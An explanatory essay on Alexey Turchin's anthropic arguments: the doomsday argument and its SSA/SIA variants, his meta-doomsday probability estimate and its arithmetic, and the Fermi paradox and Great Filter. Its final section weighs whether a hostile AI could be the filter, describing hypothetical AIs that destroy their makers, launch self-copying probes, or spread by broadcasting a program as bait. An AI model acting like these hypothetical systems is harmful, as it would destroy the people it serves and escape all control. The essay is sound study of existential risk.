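# Alexey Turchin on the doomsday argument, the Fermi paradox and AI risk

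## The doomsday argument, the Fermi paradox and two rules for reasoning as an observer

Alexey Turchin is an independent researcher on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or loses its future for good. He published the arguments examined here on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, and on the discussion forum LessWrong, mostly between 2018 and 2022. The two main papers, both from 2018, are the draft *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* and *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*.

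These arguments start from the facts that we live early in what could be a very long human history, that we see no aliens, and that no past catastrophe has killed us. According to the doomsday argument, the first fact means we should expect a shorter human future than we otherwise would. Physicists and philosophers had debated this argument for decades before Turchin took it up, and he relies on two older versions. One uses only the age of the thing whose future is being estimated, and the other uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

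### Gott's formula

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no special reason to be there at that time, so he treated his visit as a random moment in the wall's life. A random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of a lifetime. If his visit did, the wall would last for between a third of its current age and three times that age again, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

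Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the same reasoning to humanity with a wider margin. Call r the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has already passed. Then

future = past × (1 − r) / r

If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out the first and last 2.5%. The future is 39 times as long as the past at r = 1/40 and 1/39 as long at r = 39/40, so with 95% confidence it lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old, which gives it another 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

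That range hardly sounds like doom. Gott (2007) points out in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that it is about what one would guess from other species, since *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and mammal species average about 2 million. But the range excludes the billions of years that people have in mind when they talk of settling the galaxy.

Gott also reports tests of his formula. On the day his 1993 paper came out, he listed the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. The 40 that had closed by the time of his later paper all did so within the predicted limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that same day, the formula was right for 295 by July 2003, wrong for 17 and undecided for one. These results are less impressive than they look, because on an arbitrary date roughly 95% of the things then running will be in the middle 95% of their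 runs, whatever they are. The tests confirm that arithmetic, but they don't show whether 95% is the right confidence for one particular item about which we know something more.

Gott's own example of Bill Clinton shows the difference. Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the formula predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Someone who knew the constitutional term limits and the history of the office could narrow that to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott replies that we have no such records for other intelligent species, so the crude formula may be the best we can do for humanity. Bostrom (2002), in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, disagrees, arguing that we know a good deal that bears on our survival and that a formula that ignores it cannot give the right probability. The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from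 present age*, also disagrees, and would allow Gott's rule only where the phenomenon has no identifiable time scales.

### Counting people instead of years

Years are also the wrong unit if the random draw is of a person, because population has grown so much that someone picked at random from everyone who has lived so far would probably come from late in human history. The usual fix is to count births. A person's birth rank is her position in the sequence of all humans, and Turchin puts ours at about 100 billion. (Other authors say 60 or 70 billion, which changes the result little.) There is a 5% chance of being among the first 5% of all humans, so with 95% confidence the total is less than 20 times our rank, or 2 trillion people.

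If the population settles at 10 billion people who each live 100 years, 100 million people are born each year. The remaining 1.9 trillion births would then take 19,000 years, which Turchin rounds to 20,000.

He remarks that this is 400 times sooner than Gott's limit of almost 8 million years. That comparison doubles the difference by mixing two kinds of limit. Gott's 95% range leaves out 2.5% at each end, while the birth-rank figure leaves out 5% at one end. With Gott's two-sided limits, counting births gives humanity between 26 and 39,000 more years. Counting births instead of years therefore lowers both ends of the range about 200-fold.

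Drawing so much from a choice of unit requires a justification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that justification its standard name and form, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Bostrom and Ćirković write in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that each of us should reason like "a random sample from the set of all observers in one's reference class". SSA is a rule for setting the probability that I am a particular observer, given that the world is a particular way. It doesn't require believing that a lottery took place before we were conceived.

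The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw, and SSA does not fix its boundaries. It could include all humans, or all humans and their machine or post-human successors. The cosmologist Ken Olum (2000) shows why the choice matters with an invented case in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans, and on tails ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees are outside the reference class, you have learned nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 50%. If they are inside it, you would almost certainly have been a chimpanzee on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 99%. The answer therefore depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know that you are not a chimpanzee.

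### Carter and Leslie's update

Gott's formula does not use our beliefs about nuclear war, asteroids or any other danger. The physicist Brandon Carter had earlier devised a version that does, but he did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie first set it out in print in 1989. In this version, we start with an ordinary estimate of the danger, the prior probability, and then work out how likely our birth rank would be under each hypothesis about the future. Under SSA, the chance of holding any particular rank in a world of N people is 1/N, so a low rank is more likely in a small world than in a large one.

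Turchin's example has two possible futures. In the short world 50 billion people ever live, and in the long world 5 trillion do. Suppose the evidence about actual dangers gives the short world a probability of 1%. Any rank that occurs in both worlds is 100 times likelier in the short one, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(short | rank) = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 50.25%

The probability of the short world has risen from 1% to about 50%. The example's figure of 50 billion people is too low for our world, since 100 billion people have already been born, but only the ratio between the two worlds' populations affects the result. Using 200 billion and 20 trillion would give the same answer. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, uses 200 billion and 200 trillion, a ratio of 1,000, which raises a prior of 5% for the short world to 98%.

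Leslie stressed that this is a probability shift. It multiplies the odds of the short world, but the starting odds still come from ordinary evidence. In Turchin's example, someone who starts at one in a million ends at about one in ten thousand. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds in *Reasoning about doom* that the striking final numbers depend heavily on pretending that only two futures are possible. If the total number of humans could instead be any number up to some enormous limit, all equally likely beforehand, then after the update a total of exactly 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion. But there are far more large totals than small ones, and when Schwarz adds up the probabilities, we are much more likely to be in the first half of humanity than in the second. We also know much more than our birth rank, including that the population has been growing.

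So neither the 50% nor the 98% is a reliable estimate of anything. The shift itself is harder to dismiss, because whatever the priors, SSA with all humans as the reference class moves probability from any larger total number of humans to any smaller one that is still possible.

### How the self-indication assumption cancels the update

There is a second rule, and it undoes the shift completely. The self-indication assumption (SIA) says that, given that you exist, you should, other things being equal, favour "hypotheses according to which many observers exist" over those with few. In its exact form, a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains. LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* gives the other common phrasing, in which an observer reasons as if drawn from all possible observers, where SSA draws only from those who actually exist. (Turchin's draft prints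 Bostrom's wording of SIA under the name of SSA. Its reasoning about the two rules is otherwise the usual one.)

In Turchin's example, the long world has 100 times as many people as the short one, so under SIA your existence multiplies the long world's weight by 100. This lowers the probability of the short world from 1% to about 0.01% before you consider your birth rank. Your rank is 100 times more likely in the short world, so learning it raises that probability back to exactly 1%.

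| | Short world | Long world |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| Prior, from ordinary evidence | 1% | 99% |
| SSA alone, after learning the birth rank | 50.25% | 49.75% |
| With SIA, before learning the birth rank | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| With SIA, after learning the birth rank | 1% | 99% |

Olum shows that the cancellation holds for any N. The weight for existing is N and the chance of a given rank is 1/N, so their product is always 1 and only the prior remains. Bostrom and Ćirković credit the first version of this argument to Dennis Dieks in 1992, and the first proof of exact cancellation to Kopf and colleagues in 1994. Bostrom and Ćirković accept the algebra but dispute SIA.

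The conclusion now depends on which rule is right, and Olum's thought experiment shows most clearly how the two sides differ. A large pool of volunteers wait while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. She puts ten of them into numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. In one design she picks them at random. If you find yourself in a room, tails is 99% likely, because you were 100 times likelier to be picked on tails than on heads. If you then see that your room number is ten or lower, the probability of tails falls back to 50%. In the other design she has promised to include you however the coin lands. Being in a room is then no evidence about the coin, and seeing a number of ten or lower raises the probability of heads from 50% to 99%.

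The first design works like SIA, and the second like SSA without SIA. Olum thinks being born must be like being picked at random, not like being on the guaranteed list. In the guaranteed design, one participant has a privilege that most of the others lack, so they cannot all reason in the same way, whereas nothing marks out any one of us as a person who had to exist.

But SIA has a counterintuitive consequence, which Bostrom and Ćirković illustrate with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, equally well supported by the evidence, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they prepare a cheap experiment to decide between them, the philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times likelier. Olum accepts that she would be right if the two theories started out equally probable,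 but suggests that they may not, because a theory might deserve less credence the larger the universe it postulates. Bostrom and Ćirković find no such preference among cosmologists, who readily accept enormous universes. They also construct a second case to which Olum's suggestion does not apply, because the two universes are the same size and differ only in their density of observers.

SSA also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Schwarz imagines a device that will kill everyone if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee millions of years of interplanetary survival if it is odd. Given our early birth rank, SSA implies that we should be almost certain the digit is even, without measuring anything. This looks as presumptuous as the philosopher's conclusion. In one of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve know that a child would mean billions of descendants, and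 they conclude that Eve has less than a one in a billion chance of getting pregnant.

One can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument, as Bostrom and Ćirković do. They hold that the reference class can differ from one observer to another, and even from one moment to the next, and that the doomsday argument works only if one picks a class that nobody is obliged to pick. Turchin takes no side in this disagreement, but treats it as a reason to give the doomsday argument some probability of being valid. He bases his estimate of extinction risk on that probability.

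### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

Turchin's second fact is that the sky looks empty. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the many places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) starts from the observation that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. Within a million years, our descendants seem to have at least a one in a thousand chance of expanding across the galaxy at close to the speed of light. A civilization that had done this nearby would have left visible marks, by taking apart planets or enclosing stars to collect their energy, yet lifeless physical processes explain everything astronomers see. Hanson lists the steps from dead matter to such an expansion: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals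 with big brains, our present stage, and then colonization. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is his name for whatever stops almost all matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. An early filter lies before our stage of development, for instance at the first reproducing molecule, and a late filter lies after it. Hanson stresses that this reasoning has a different basis from Gott's and Leslie's, and that the size of the filter depends little on further assumptions. The choice between SSA and SIA does affect where the filter seems to lie, and Katja Grace has used SIA to argue that it is late.

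## Turchin's estimate of extinction risk from the doomsday argument

In 2015 Turchin posted a map of the doomsday argument literature on LessWrong, sorting the versions of the argument and the attempts to refute it. He suggested that until someone refutes every version in a way that most researchers accept, we should give the argument some probability of being valid. Its conclusion is also a probability, so we can combine the two. Turchin called this the meta-doomsday argument. He gave no numbers in the map, but concluded that the total risk of extinction is higher than we would otherwise think, which he took as a reason for caution and not for fatalism.

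Turchin added the numbers in a draft he wrote in 2018 and 2019. He treats the validity of the doomsday argument as a case of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that reasoning alone could settle but hasn't yet. For example, someone who hasn't computed the thousandth digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Turchin thinks we are in a similar position with the doomsday argument, because reading everything on it would take months or years, and people who have read a lot of it still disagree.

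He multiplies L, the probability that the argument is valid, by the risk it predicts, and says that if the argument is invalid we have no information about the end. But our ordinary evidence about nuclear war or pandemics would still be there, so the full formula is

P(doom) = L × P(doom if the argument is valid) + (1 − L) × P(doom on ordinary evidence)

In the earlier example, a valid doomsday argument raised the danger from 1% to about 50%. Someone who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being valid should then put the danger at 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 6%. This is the strongest support for Turchin's approach, because even someone who is 90% sure the argument is wrong can't ignore it. Applying the approach is difficult because it requires finding L.

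### Counting supporters and opponents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, had proposed handling logical uncertainty with prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a statement will turn out true. Turchin treats the doomsday literature as an informal market where authors stake their reputations. He counts eight supporters: Gott, Carter, Leslie, Bostrom, Katja Grace, Alexander Vilenkin, Willard Wells and Fergus Simpson. His 11 opponents include Caves, Olum, Dieks and the philosopher Elliott Sober. That gives the argument a probability of 8/19, or 0.42, of being correct.

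He then worries that a famous claim attracts lesser-known critics who hope to make a career by refuting it, so he weights the authors by h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) The supporters' indices total 188, an average of 23.5, and the opponents' total 158, an average of 7.9. Turchin divides the supporters' average by the sum of the two averages, 23.5/31.4, and takes the result, which he gives as 0.74, as the probability that the argument is valid.

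Finally, Turchin divides the 0.74 between a mild and a strong version of the prediction. Gott and Vilenkin support the mild version, in which extinction may be thousands or millions of years away. The other six support the strong version, in which it comes within the next century or the next few. Turchin assigns a third of the probability to the mild version and two thirds, or 0.49, to the strong one. He rounds the latter to a 0.5 probability of human extinction in the next few centuries.

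Turchin divided 158 by 20 to get the opponents' average of 7.9, but he lists 11 opponents, so the average should be 14.4. He also gives the mild version a share of a third, but if two of the eight supporters hold it, its share is a quarter.

| Step | Turchin | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' average h-index | 188 / 8 = 23.5 | 188 / 8 = 23.5 |
| Opponents' average h-index | 158 / 20 = 7.9 | 158 / 11 = 14.4 |
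| Probability that some version is valid | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Share for the strong version | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Probability that the strong version is valid | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The first slip made the result too high and the second made it too low, so they nearly cancel.

A more serious problem is that Turchin treats 0.49, the probability that the strong version is valid, as the probability of extinction. He does this by describing the strong version as one in which extinction soon is inevitable. But Carter and Leslie's argument only multiplies the odds we started with. If it raises a 1% danger to 50%, the formula gives 0.49 × 50% + 0.51 × 1%, or about 25%. An appendix to the draft puts the risk at "something like 25 per cent" without deriving it, though Turchin may have had a calculation like this in mind. In another of his examples, the doomsday argument raises an ordinary estimate of 10% to 99%,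 and the formula gives 54%. If we start at one in a million and multiply the odds as in the first example, it gives about one in 20,000. The answer therefore depends heavily on the ordinary estimate of the danger, which can't be found by counting authors.

### Can citations measure validity?

An h-index covers everything a person has published. Caves has the highest among the opponents, 50, mostly for work in quantum physics. Vilenkin's 66 comes mostly from cosmology. Grace has an h-index of 3, although Turchin ranks her version of the doomsday argument, which infers that the Great Filter lies ahead of us, as the strongest.

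Averaging makes this worse. If an unknown author with an h-index of 1 published a new refutation, the opponents' average would fall from 14.4 to 13.3, but the probability that the doomsday argument is valid would rise from 0.62 to 0.64. Comparing totals instead of averages would avoid this and would give 0.54. Turchin describes the method as using medians, which are 15 and 10 and would give 0.60.

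The sorting into camps is also doubtful. Turchin describes Bostrom as uncertain but counts him as a supporter, and by implication a supporter of the strong version. He counts Olum as an opponent but Vilenkin as a supporter, citing one of Vilenkin's joint papers with Olum on the "universal" doomsday argument, in which our early position is evidence that long-lived civilizations are rare everywhere. Olum and Vilenkin both seem to belong on both lists, because one can reject Carter and Leslie's version and accept another.

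Publishing a paper also differs from placing a bet, because traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, whereas waiting will never settle this question. Turchin illustrates this with a story about a plague that is about to kill the last humans. One surviving scientist says that the doomsday argument has been proved right. Another says that the plague proves nothing, because it was a coin toss that humanity happened to lose. A third thinks that with so many dangerous technologies some catastrophe was bound to happen, and that this supports the argument even if the plague doesn't.

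Turchin admits that the metric is imperfect and that people could game it. He also discounts Caves because he considers Caves's interpretation obviously flawed, and he says that Caves accounts for most of the opponents' weight, though the actual share is less than a third. But if we can dismiss Caves by reading his argument, we could judge the other 18 authors the same way, and the citation counts would be unnecessary. Turchin finally settles on roughly even odds "for practical reasons". That seems a fair description of a field where informed people disagree, but it is a judgement to which the calculation adds little.

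### People who think about the doomsday argument

Turchin's preferred reference class, the people who think about the doomsday argument, makes the prediction much more alarming. He calls these people "DA-Doomers" and considers them the natural class. He argues that he can't be a random draw from all animals, because a zebra could not wonder about the argument, and most humans have never wondered about it either.

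This class is small and young. Carter was its first member, in 1973, but Turchin starts counting in 1993, when Gott's paper brought the idea to a wide audience. By that count, the class was 25 years old in 2018. Gott's rule then gives it a 50% chance of ending within another 25 years, so its median end date is 2043. Turchin remarks that many predictions of a technological singularity or of the end of the world fall between 2030 and 2050.

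He also counted papers on the argument, using Google Scholar, and found 14 from 1989 to 1994, then 15, 24, 18 and 20 in the next four six-year periods. That is about 100 in all, so there is a 50% chance that researchers will write at most 100 more, which at the recent pace would take until about 2049. He gives 1,000 articles as the limit at 95% confidence, which would take about 270 years to reach. But under the rule he uses for births, the limit would be 20 times the present number, or 2,000 articles, which would take about 570 years.

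The date of 2043 also conflicts with a condition that Turchin sets. Carter could not treat himself as a random member of the class, because whoever discovers an idea always comes first. Turchin writes that for everyone else, the random moment is when they discover the idea, since the present moment is always later. Yet he calculated 2043 from the year he was writing. He had been thinking about this reference class since at least 2007, when it was 14 years old. Counting from 2007 puts the median end at 2021, and people were still writing about the doomsday argument well after that.

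Even if we accept the 2043 date, it need not mark a catastrophe. Turchin holds that "for each reference class, DA predicts its own end", and the class of people who think about the doomsday argument could end for harmless reasons. Someone might publish a refutation so clear that anyone who looks up the argument immediately learns that it fails. People might also lose interest, or stop being surprised at how early they live. The class of biological humans could likewise end because cyborgs or a single superintelligent AI replaced them. Turchin says the doomsday argument is no puzzle in such a future, because the replacement is the end it predicts.

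This concession makes the method much less useful for forecasting extinction. In Turchin's table of predictions, at 95% confidence, *Homo sapiens* ends within 4 million years, civilization within 100,000 years, and the class of people who know the doomsday argument by the 24th century. Smaller classes have earlier predicted ends, but it is also easier to think of ways they could end without anyone dying.

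The essayist Gwern parodied the method in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025). LessWrong had existed for 16 years and contained 44 earlier mentions of the doomsday argument, so the median forecast was 44 more mentions over another 16 years, ending in 2041. Gwern then found Turchin's estimate of 2043 and jokingly credited the agreement to "divine benevolence". The agreement is unsurprising because the formula gives a date a few decades away for anything that began a few decades ago. The date also gets later each time the calculation is repeated. Someone repeating Turchin's in 2026, still counting from 1993, would get 2059.

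Gwern also posted the piece on LessWrong, as *The Meta-LessWrong Doomsday Argument (MLWDA) predicts long AI timelines* (2025). A user called robo replied that he had thought about the doomsday argument more than daily for 15 years, so anyone who finds himself thinking about it has a decent chance of being robo. This is a problem for Turchin's class, because if we sample thoughts about the argument instead of people, a few enthusiasts make up much of the class, and when it ends depends on how long they stay interested.

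### Forecasting AI by the same rule

Turchin applies the same rule to artificial intelligence. Research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and he first wrote about using his own position in this way in 2016, 60 years later. The rule then gives a 50% chance that general AI arrives, or that research stops for some other reason, by 2076. He noted that this date was not far from the median in an expert survey led by Grace, which he gives as 2062.

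Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, repeats the calculation with a start in 1951 and an observer in 2018, which gives 2085. But the number of AI researchers had grown about tenfold. If each researcher has the same chance of finding the crucial idea, the remaining 67 years shrink to about seven, and the date becomes 2025. Adjusting for the number of researchers changes the unit, as counting births instead of years does, and the rule doesn't determine which unit is right. Turchin calls this part of the paper speculation and relies mainly on trends in hardware and in neural network performance.

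Evidence of that kind now points to a much earlier date than 2076. By late 2026 AI agents could complete some research tasks on their own that would take a person several hours. Given this, leaving half the probability for the years after 2076 would be odd. Turchin would probably agree, since he calls the doomsday argument a vague instrument and writes that "any practical data beats it".

### Caves, Dieks and the replies on LessWrong

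Caves based his objection on that point. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, that it would not live to twice its present age. The odds were 2:1 in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long, so someone who trusted the rule should have been glad to accept, but anyone who knows how long dogs live would refuse.

Turchin objects that Caves chose old dogs rather than random ones. He says the doomsday argument is statistical, so an unusual case can't refute it, just as one fast molecule can't refute a measurement of the air's temperature. He had made a similar complaint in the comments on his 2015 map, where he remembered Caves's example as being about a very young child and called the choice cheating. A user called Avo replied that a randomly chosen person could well be one month old. Avo argued that anyone who knows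 this is unusual already knows something about human lifespans, and is relying on that knowledge rather than on the child's age.

Another user, gjm, stated Caves's position more exactly. Caves agrees that about half of a thousand random people are in the first half of their lives. But he denies that we should give each of them a 50% chance of this once we know their ages, because we also know roughly how long people live. Turchin replied that there was nothing to disagree with. He wrote that the doomsday argument gives weaker predictions than real information about lifespans, so we should use it where we have no such information. He imagined an alien who knows only that no mammal lives for a million years. If the alien meets one 60-year-old human, it can conclude that people typically live for less than about 1,000 years, a much lower limit than it had before.

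Avo pressed the question of whether humanity's future is more like the alien's problem or the dog owner's. In Avo's example, a biologist puts a small colony of bacteria in a dish and expects, from everything he knows, a 50% chance of exponential growth. If the colony grows, its first members will be very unusual among all the bacteria that ever live in the dish. Turchin said the biologist probably shouldn't lower his estimate when he hears of the doomsday argument, because the biologist has a lot of information about the subject. But we also have a lot of information about nuclear weapons, asteroids and pandemics, so the same answer seems to apply to us.

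Turchin resisted that step. He wrote that if he were Adam and thought humanity had a 50% chance of growing exponentially, finding himself to be the first man would oblige him to lower that estimate. Avo had already argued against treating the insider differently, because if a bacterium in the dish could make a better forecast than the biologist, the biologist should copy its reasoning. If the colonies in 500 of a thousand dishes were going to grow, a founding bacterium that gave its colony a 50% chance of growth would be well calibrated across the dishes. One that used the doomsday argument would call growth almost impossible and be badly wrong in 500 of them. A defender can reply that humanity may be the only civilization, which would leave only one dish. Turchin does list the absence of extraterrestrial civilizations among the assumptions of Carter's version, but that makes its validity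 depend on whether such civilizations exist, which we don't know.

Avo thought the decisive objection came from a 2007 paper by Dieks, *Reasoning about the future*. In Turchin's example, we begin with a 1% probability for the short world, then update on our birth rank as if we had just learned it. But when we arrived at the 1%, we already knew that we live now, near the start of history if it is long. To reason as someone who might be any human who will ever live, we must start with what she would believe before learning when she lives. To be consistent with our 1%, she must give the short world only about 0.01%. Learning her early rank then multiplies the odds by 100 and brings her back to 1%. SIA gives the same numbers, but Dieks's argument, as Avo describes it, requires only that our beliefs before and after the update be consistent.

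A later LessWrong post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, makes the related complaint that strange conclusions follow from "arbitrarily choosing to leave out more information from your conditioning".

Turchin replied to Avo that if someone tells him they are 30, he can infer that people typically live for several decades and almost never for 1,000 years, and he asked what prior this inference used. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Dieks. People of every age are alive today, so a stranger's age is a sample from a whole lifespan, whereas nobody can sample humans who have not been born yet. Turchin also assumes no earlier estimate that already took the age into account.

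A better defence would be that the 1% comes from facts about weapons and diseases, which a historian outside our time could also know, and does not yet take into account our own place among all humans. Dieks's objection holds only if the ordinary estimate already takes it into account. If it does, Carter and Leslie's update adds nothing, and Turchin's formula gives the same risk we estimated from the dangers themselves.

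## Whether AI can be the Great Filter

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used SIA to argue that the Great Filter is probably ahead of us, even though SIA cancels Carter and Leslie's update.

### Grace's argument

Mark Xu's post *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, considers the probability that a planet produces a civilization at our stage and the probability that such a civilization then spreads through space. The product of the two must be tiny, because we see no other civilizations. So if civilizations like ours are common, almost none of them spread.

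Grace then applies SIA, which favours universes with more observers in our position. If the filter is late, more planets reach our stage, so there are more such observers. Our existence at this stage is therefore evidence that the filter is late.

Hanson explains her diagram of the argument in *Very Bad News*. It shows three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. If you are equally likely to be on any of these five planets, there is a 3/5 chance that the filter is still ahead of you.

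Turchin uses larger numbers. He starts by giving equal probability to two explanations of the empty sky. Either we are the only civilization in the observable universe, or there are a million and all of them destroy themselves before they spread. SIA multiplies the weight of the late filter by a million, so

P(late filter) = 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.999999

Even someone who initially gave the late filter a one-in-a-million chance would end up giving it about 50%. Hanson accepted SIA, which led him to reject the ordinary doomsday argument but accept this one. He wrote that he was now far more eager to improve refuges where some people might survive a catastrophe.

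Grace explains why SIA removes one doomsday argument and creates another in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In Carter and Leslie's version, the possible worlds differ only in how many people live later, and the effects of SSA and SIA cancel. But worlds can also differ in how many people are in your position. SSA then favours worlds with more such people, because those people make up a larger share of everyone, and SIA also favours these worlds, because they have larger populations. The Great Filter combines the two cases, since we don't know how many civilizations are at our stage or how many have gone further.

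### Universal doomsday

A related argument does not depend on our seeing no alien civilizations. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, assume a universe large enough to contain many civilizations. If long-lived civilizations were common, most observers would live late in one of them, so our early position is evidence that such civilizations are rare everywhere. They therefore call the argument universal doomsday. Our position is not special evidence about our own civilization, because every civilization has early members, whether or not it lasts.

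Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out how strong this evidence is. Let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilization divided by the number in a short-lived one. If every possible fraction of long-lived civilizations is equally likely beforehand, our chance of long-term survival starts at 50%. After we take our early position into account, it is

P(survival) = 1 / ln R − 1 / (R − 1)

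For R = 1 million this gives 7%. Carter and Leslie's version, starting from the same 50%, would give about one in a million. Their version assumes that all civilizations share one fate, whereas this calculation allows some to survive while others die.

The 7% figure assumes a single danger. With five independent dangers, each treated the same way, the chance of survival starts at 1 in 32, and Gerig and colleagues' formula lowers it to about 1 in 5,000. So the result depends heavily on how many dangers we think there are. It also depends on rejecting SIA, which they note would cancel universal doomsday completely. They disagree among themselves about whether to accept SIA. Turchin thinks either this argument or Grace's is probably right, but the two can't simply reinforce each other, because Grace's assumes SIA and universal doomsday works only if SIA is false.

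Both arguments do suggest looking for the same kind of cause, because whatever threatens us probably threatens civilizations in general. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin advise us to worry less about whether a particular nearby star will explode than about whether supernovae are deadlier than we believe.

### Why a hostile AI would not be enough

AI looks like a good candidate, since any technological civilization might build it. But Turchin argues that a late filter has to stop every civilization, whatever its biology or politics, because a single survivor could have filled the galaxy by now. Nuclear war fails this test because some species may unite before they discover nuclear weapons.

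A hostile AI fails it for a different reason. If it could destroy its makers, it could probably also send self-copying probes from star to star, and we should then see the AI's expansion instead of theirs. Turchin credits this point to Grace and to *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), a LessWrong post by Thrasymachus (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI). Thrasymachus concludes that the more confident you are that the filter is ahead, the less you should think of AI as the main danger, and vice versa. This doesn't show that AI is safe. If life is so rare that we are alone, there would be no earlier AI for us to see, even if AI were very likely to kill us.

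Turchin therefore concludes that either every civilization collapses before it builds advanced AI, or the AI destroys its makers and then fails. In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) proposed a mechanism for the second possibility. An AI might have goals that contradict each other, or that change whenever it examines them. Most such systems would crash, but developers trying to build a stable one might first build ones that become powerful enough to destroy a civilization before they break down.

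Turchin argued against this in the comments. Before it broke down, an AI might launch simple probes that would go on copying themselves. Some of its makers might also survive and colonize space. He doubted that 100,000 AIs would all fail in the same way. Raiden replied that a solution doesn't have to be certain to work every time, as long as it makes what we see reasonably likely. That is still demanding, because if the 100,000 AIs failed independently, an even chance of an empty sky would require each to have less than about a 1 in 144,000 chance of spreading. Raiden suggested that unstable designs might all converge on similar behaviour, which would help his case, but nobody has shown that they would converge. Turchin's 2016 objections are good reasons to doubt the possibility he left open in 2018.

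His draft on the doomsday argument is also inconsistent about AI. He lists AI first among the universal causes of extinction to prevent, but says in an appendix that the universal cause is unlikely to be AI, because some civilizations may succeed in banning it. The appendix fits better with his other papers. Turchin also doubts that we can learn much about AI from Grace's argument if the probability that an AI goes rogue doesn't depend on what kind of universe we live in, though he ends that remark with four question marks. A simple case supports his doubt. Suppose AI destroys nine civilizations in ten in every possible universe. SIA then favours universes with more civilizations, but the danger from AI stays at nine in ten.

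Turchin's preferred candidate is technological progress itself. As it accelerates, more powerful means of destruction become available to smaller groups, and eventually to individuals, so the chance that someone destroys everything keeps growing. Because this doesn't depend on any one invention, it is harder to avoid than AI alone. But it still has trouble passing the test that Turchin uses against AI, since a civilization under tight enough control might avoid it too. In the discussion of Raiden's post, James Miller asked what could destroy an industrialized planet whose absolute ruler lived for 1,000 years and could block any research he liked. Turchin answered that simple bans might not be enough against so many interacting dangers, but added that he was more inclined to think that planets like Earth are rare.

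### Would we see an AI coming?

The case against AI being the Great Filter depends on our being able to notice an AI spreading through space. If its probes set out from 100,000 light-years away, roughly the width of our galaxy, at 99.9% of the speed of light, they would arrive only 100 years after the light from their departure. At 90% of the speed of light, they would arrive about 11,000 years after it. Turchin accepts that we could not see a wave of probes moving at almost the speed of light before it reached us, and that it would then destroy us quickly. Not seeing such a wave is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

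The fact that no wave has reached us is better evidence. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if civilizations were common and spread this fast, they would soon occupy the places where later ones could arise. Most civilizations that saw an empty sky would then live early in the universe's history. We don't seem to be especially early. Turchin noted in the discussion with Raiden that about half of all stars had formed by the time the Sun did. The argument against AI as the filter therefore still holds, but it rests more on our late arrival on an uncolonized planet than on what telescopes show.

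SIA also favors slow expansion, because it leaves room for more civilizations at our stage. Xu quotes a calculation by Olson and Ord in which someone starts out thinking that a top speed of 10% or 90% of the speed of light is equally likely. After applying SIA, that person is 99.9% sure of the lower speed. So some of the probability that Grace assigns to doom could go to slow travel instead.

Turchin warns that a distant AI might also spread by transmitting plans for a computer and a program to run on it, with a promise of advanced technology as bait. He considers this the most immediate danger from aliens because we might run the program before we have a powerful AI of our own.

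### Garrett's proposal and later replies

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is the filter because it develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets. Civilizations therefore face its dangers while a single disaster can still kill everyone. Automated weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might release a lethal virus. Garrett estimates that a civilization can communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years before such a disaster.

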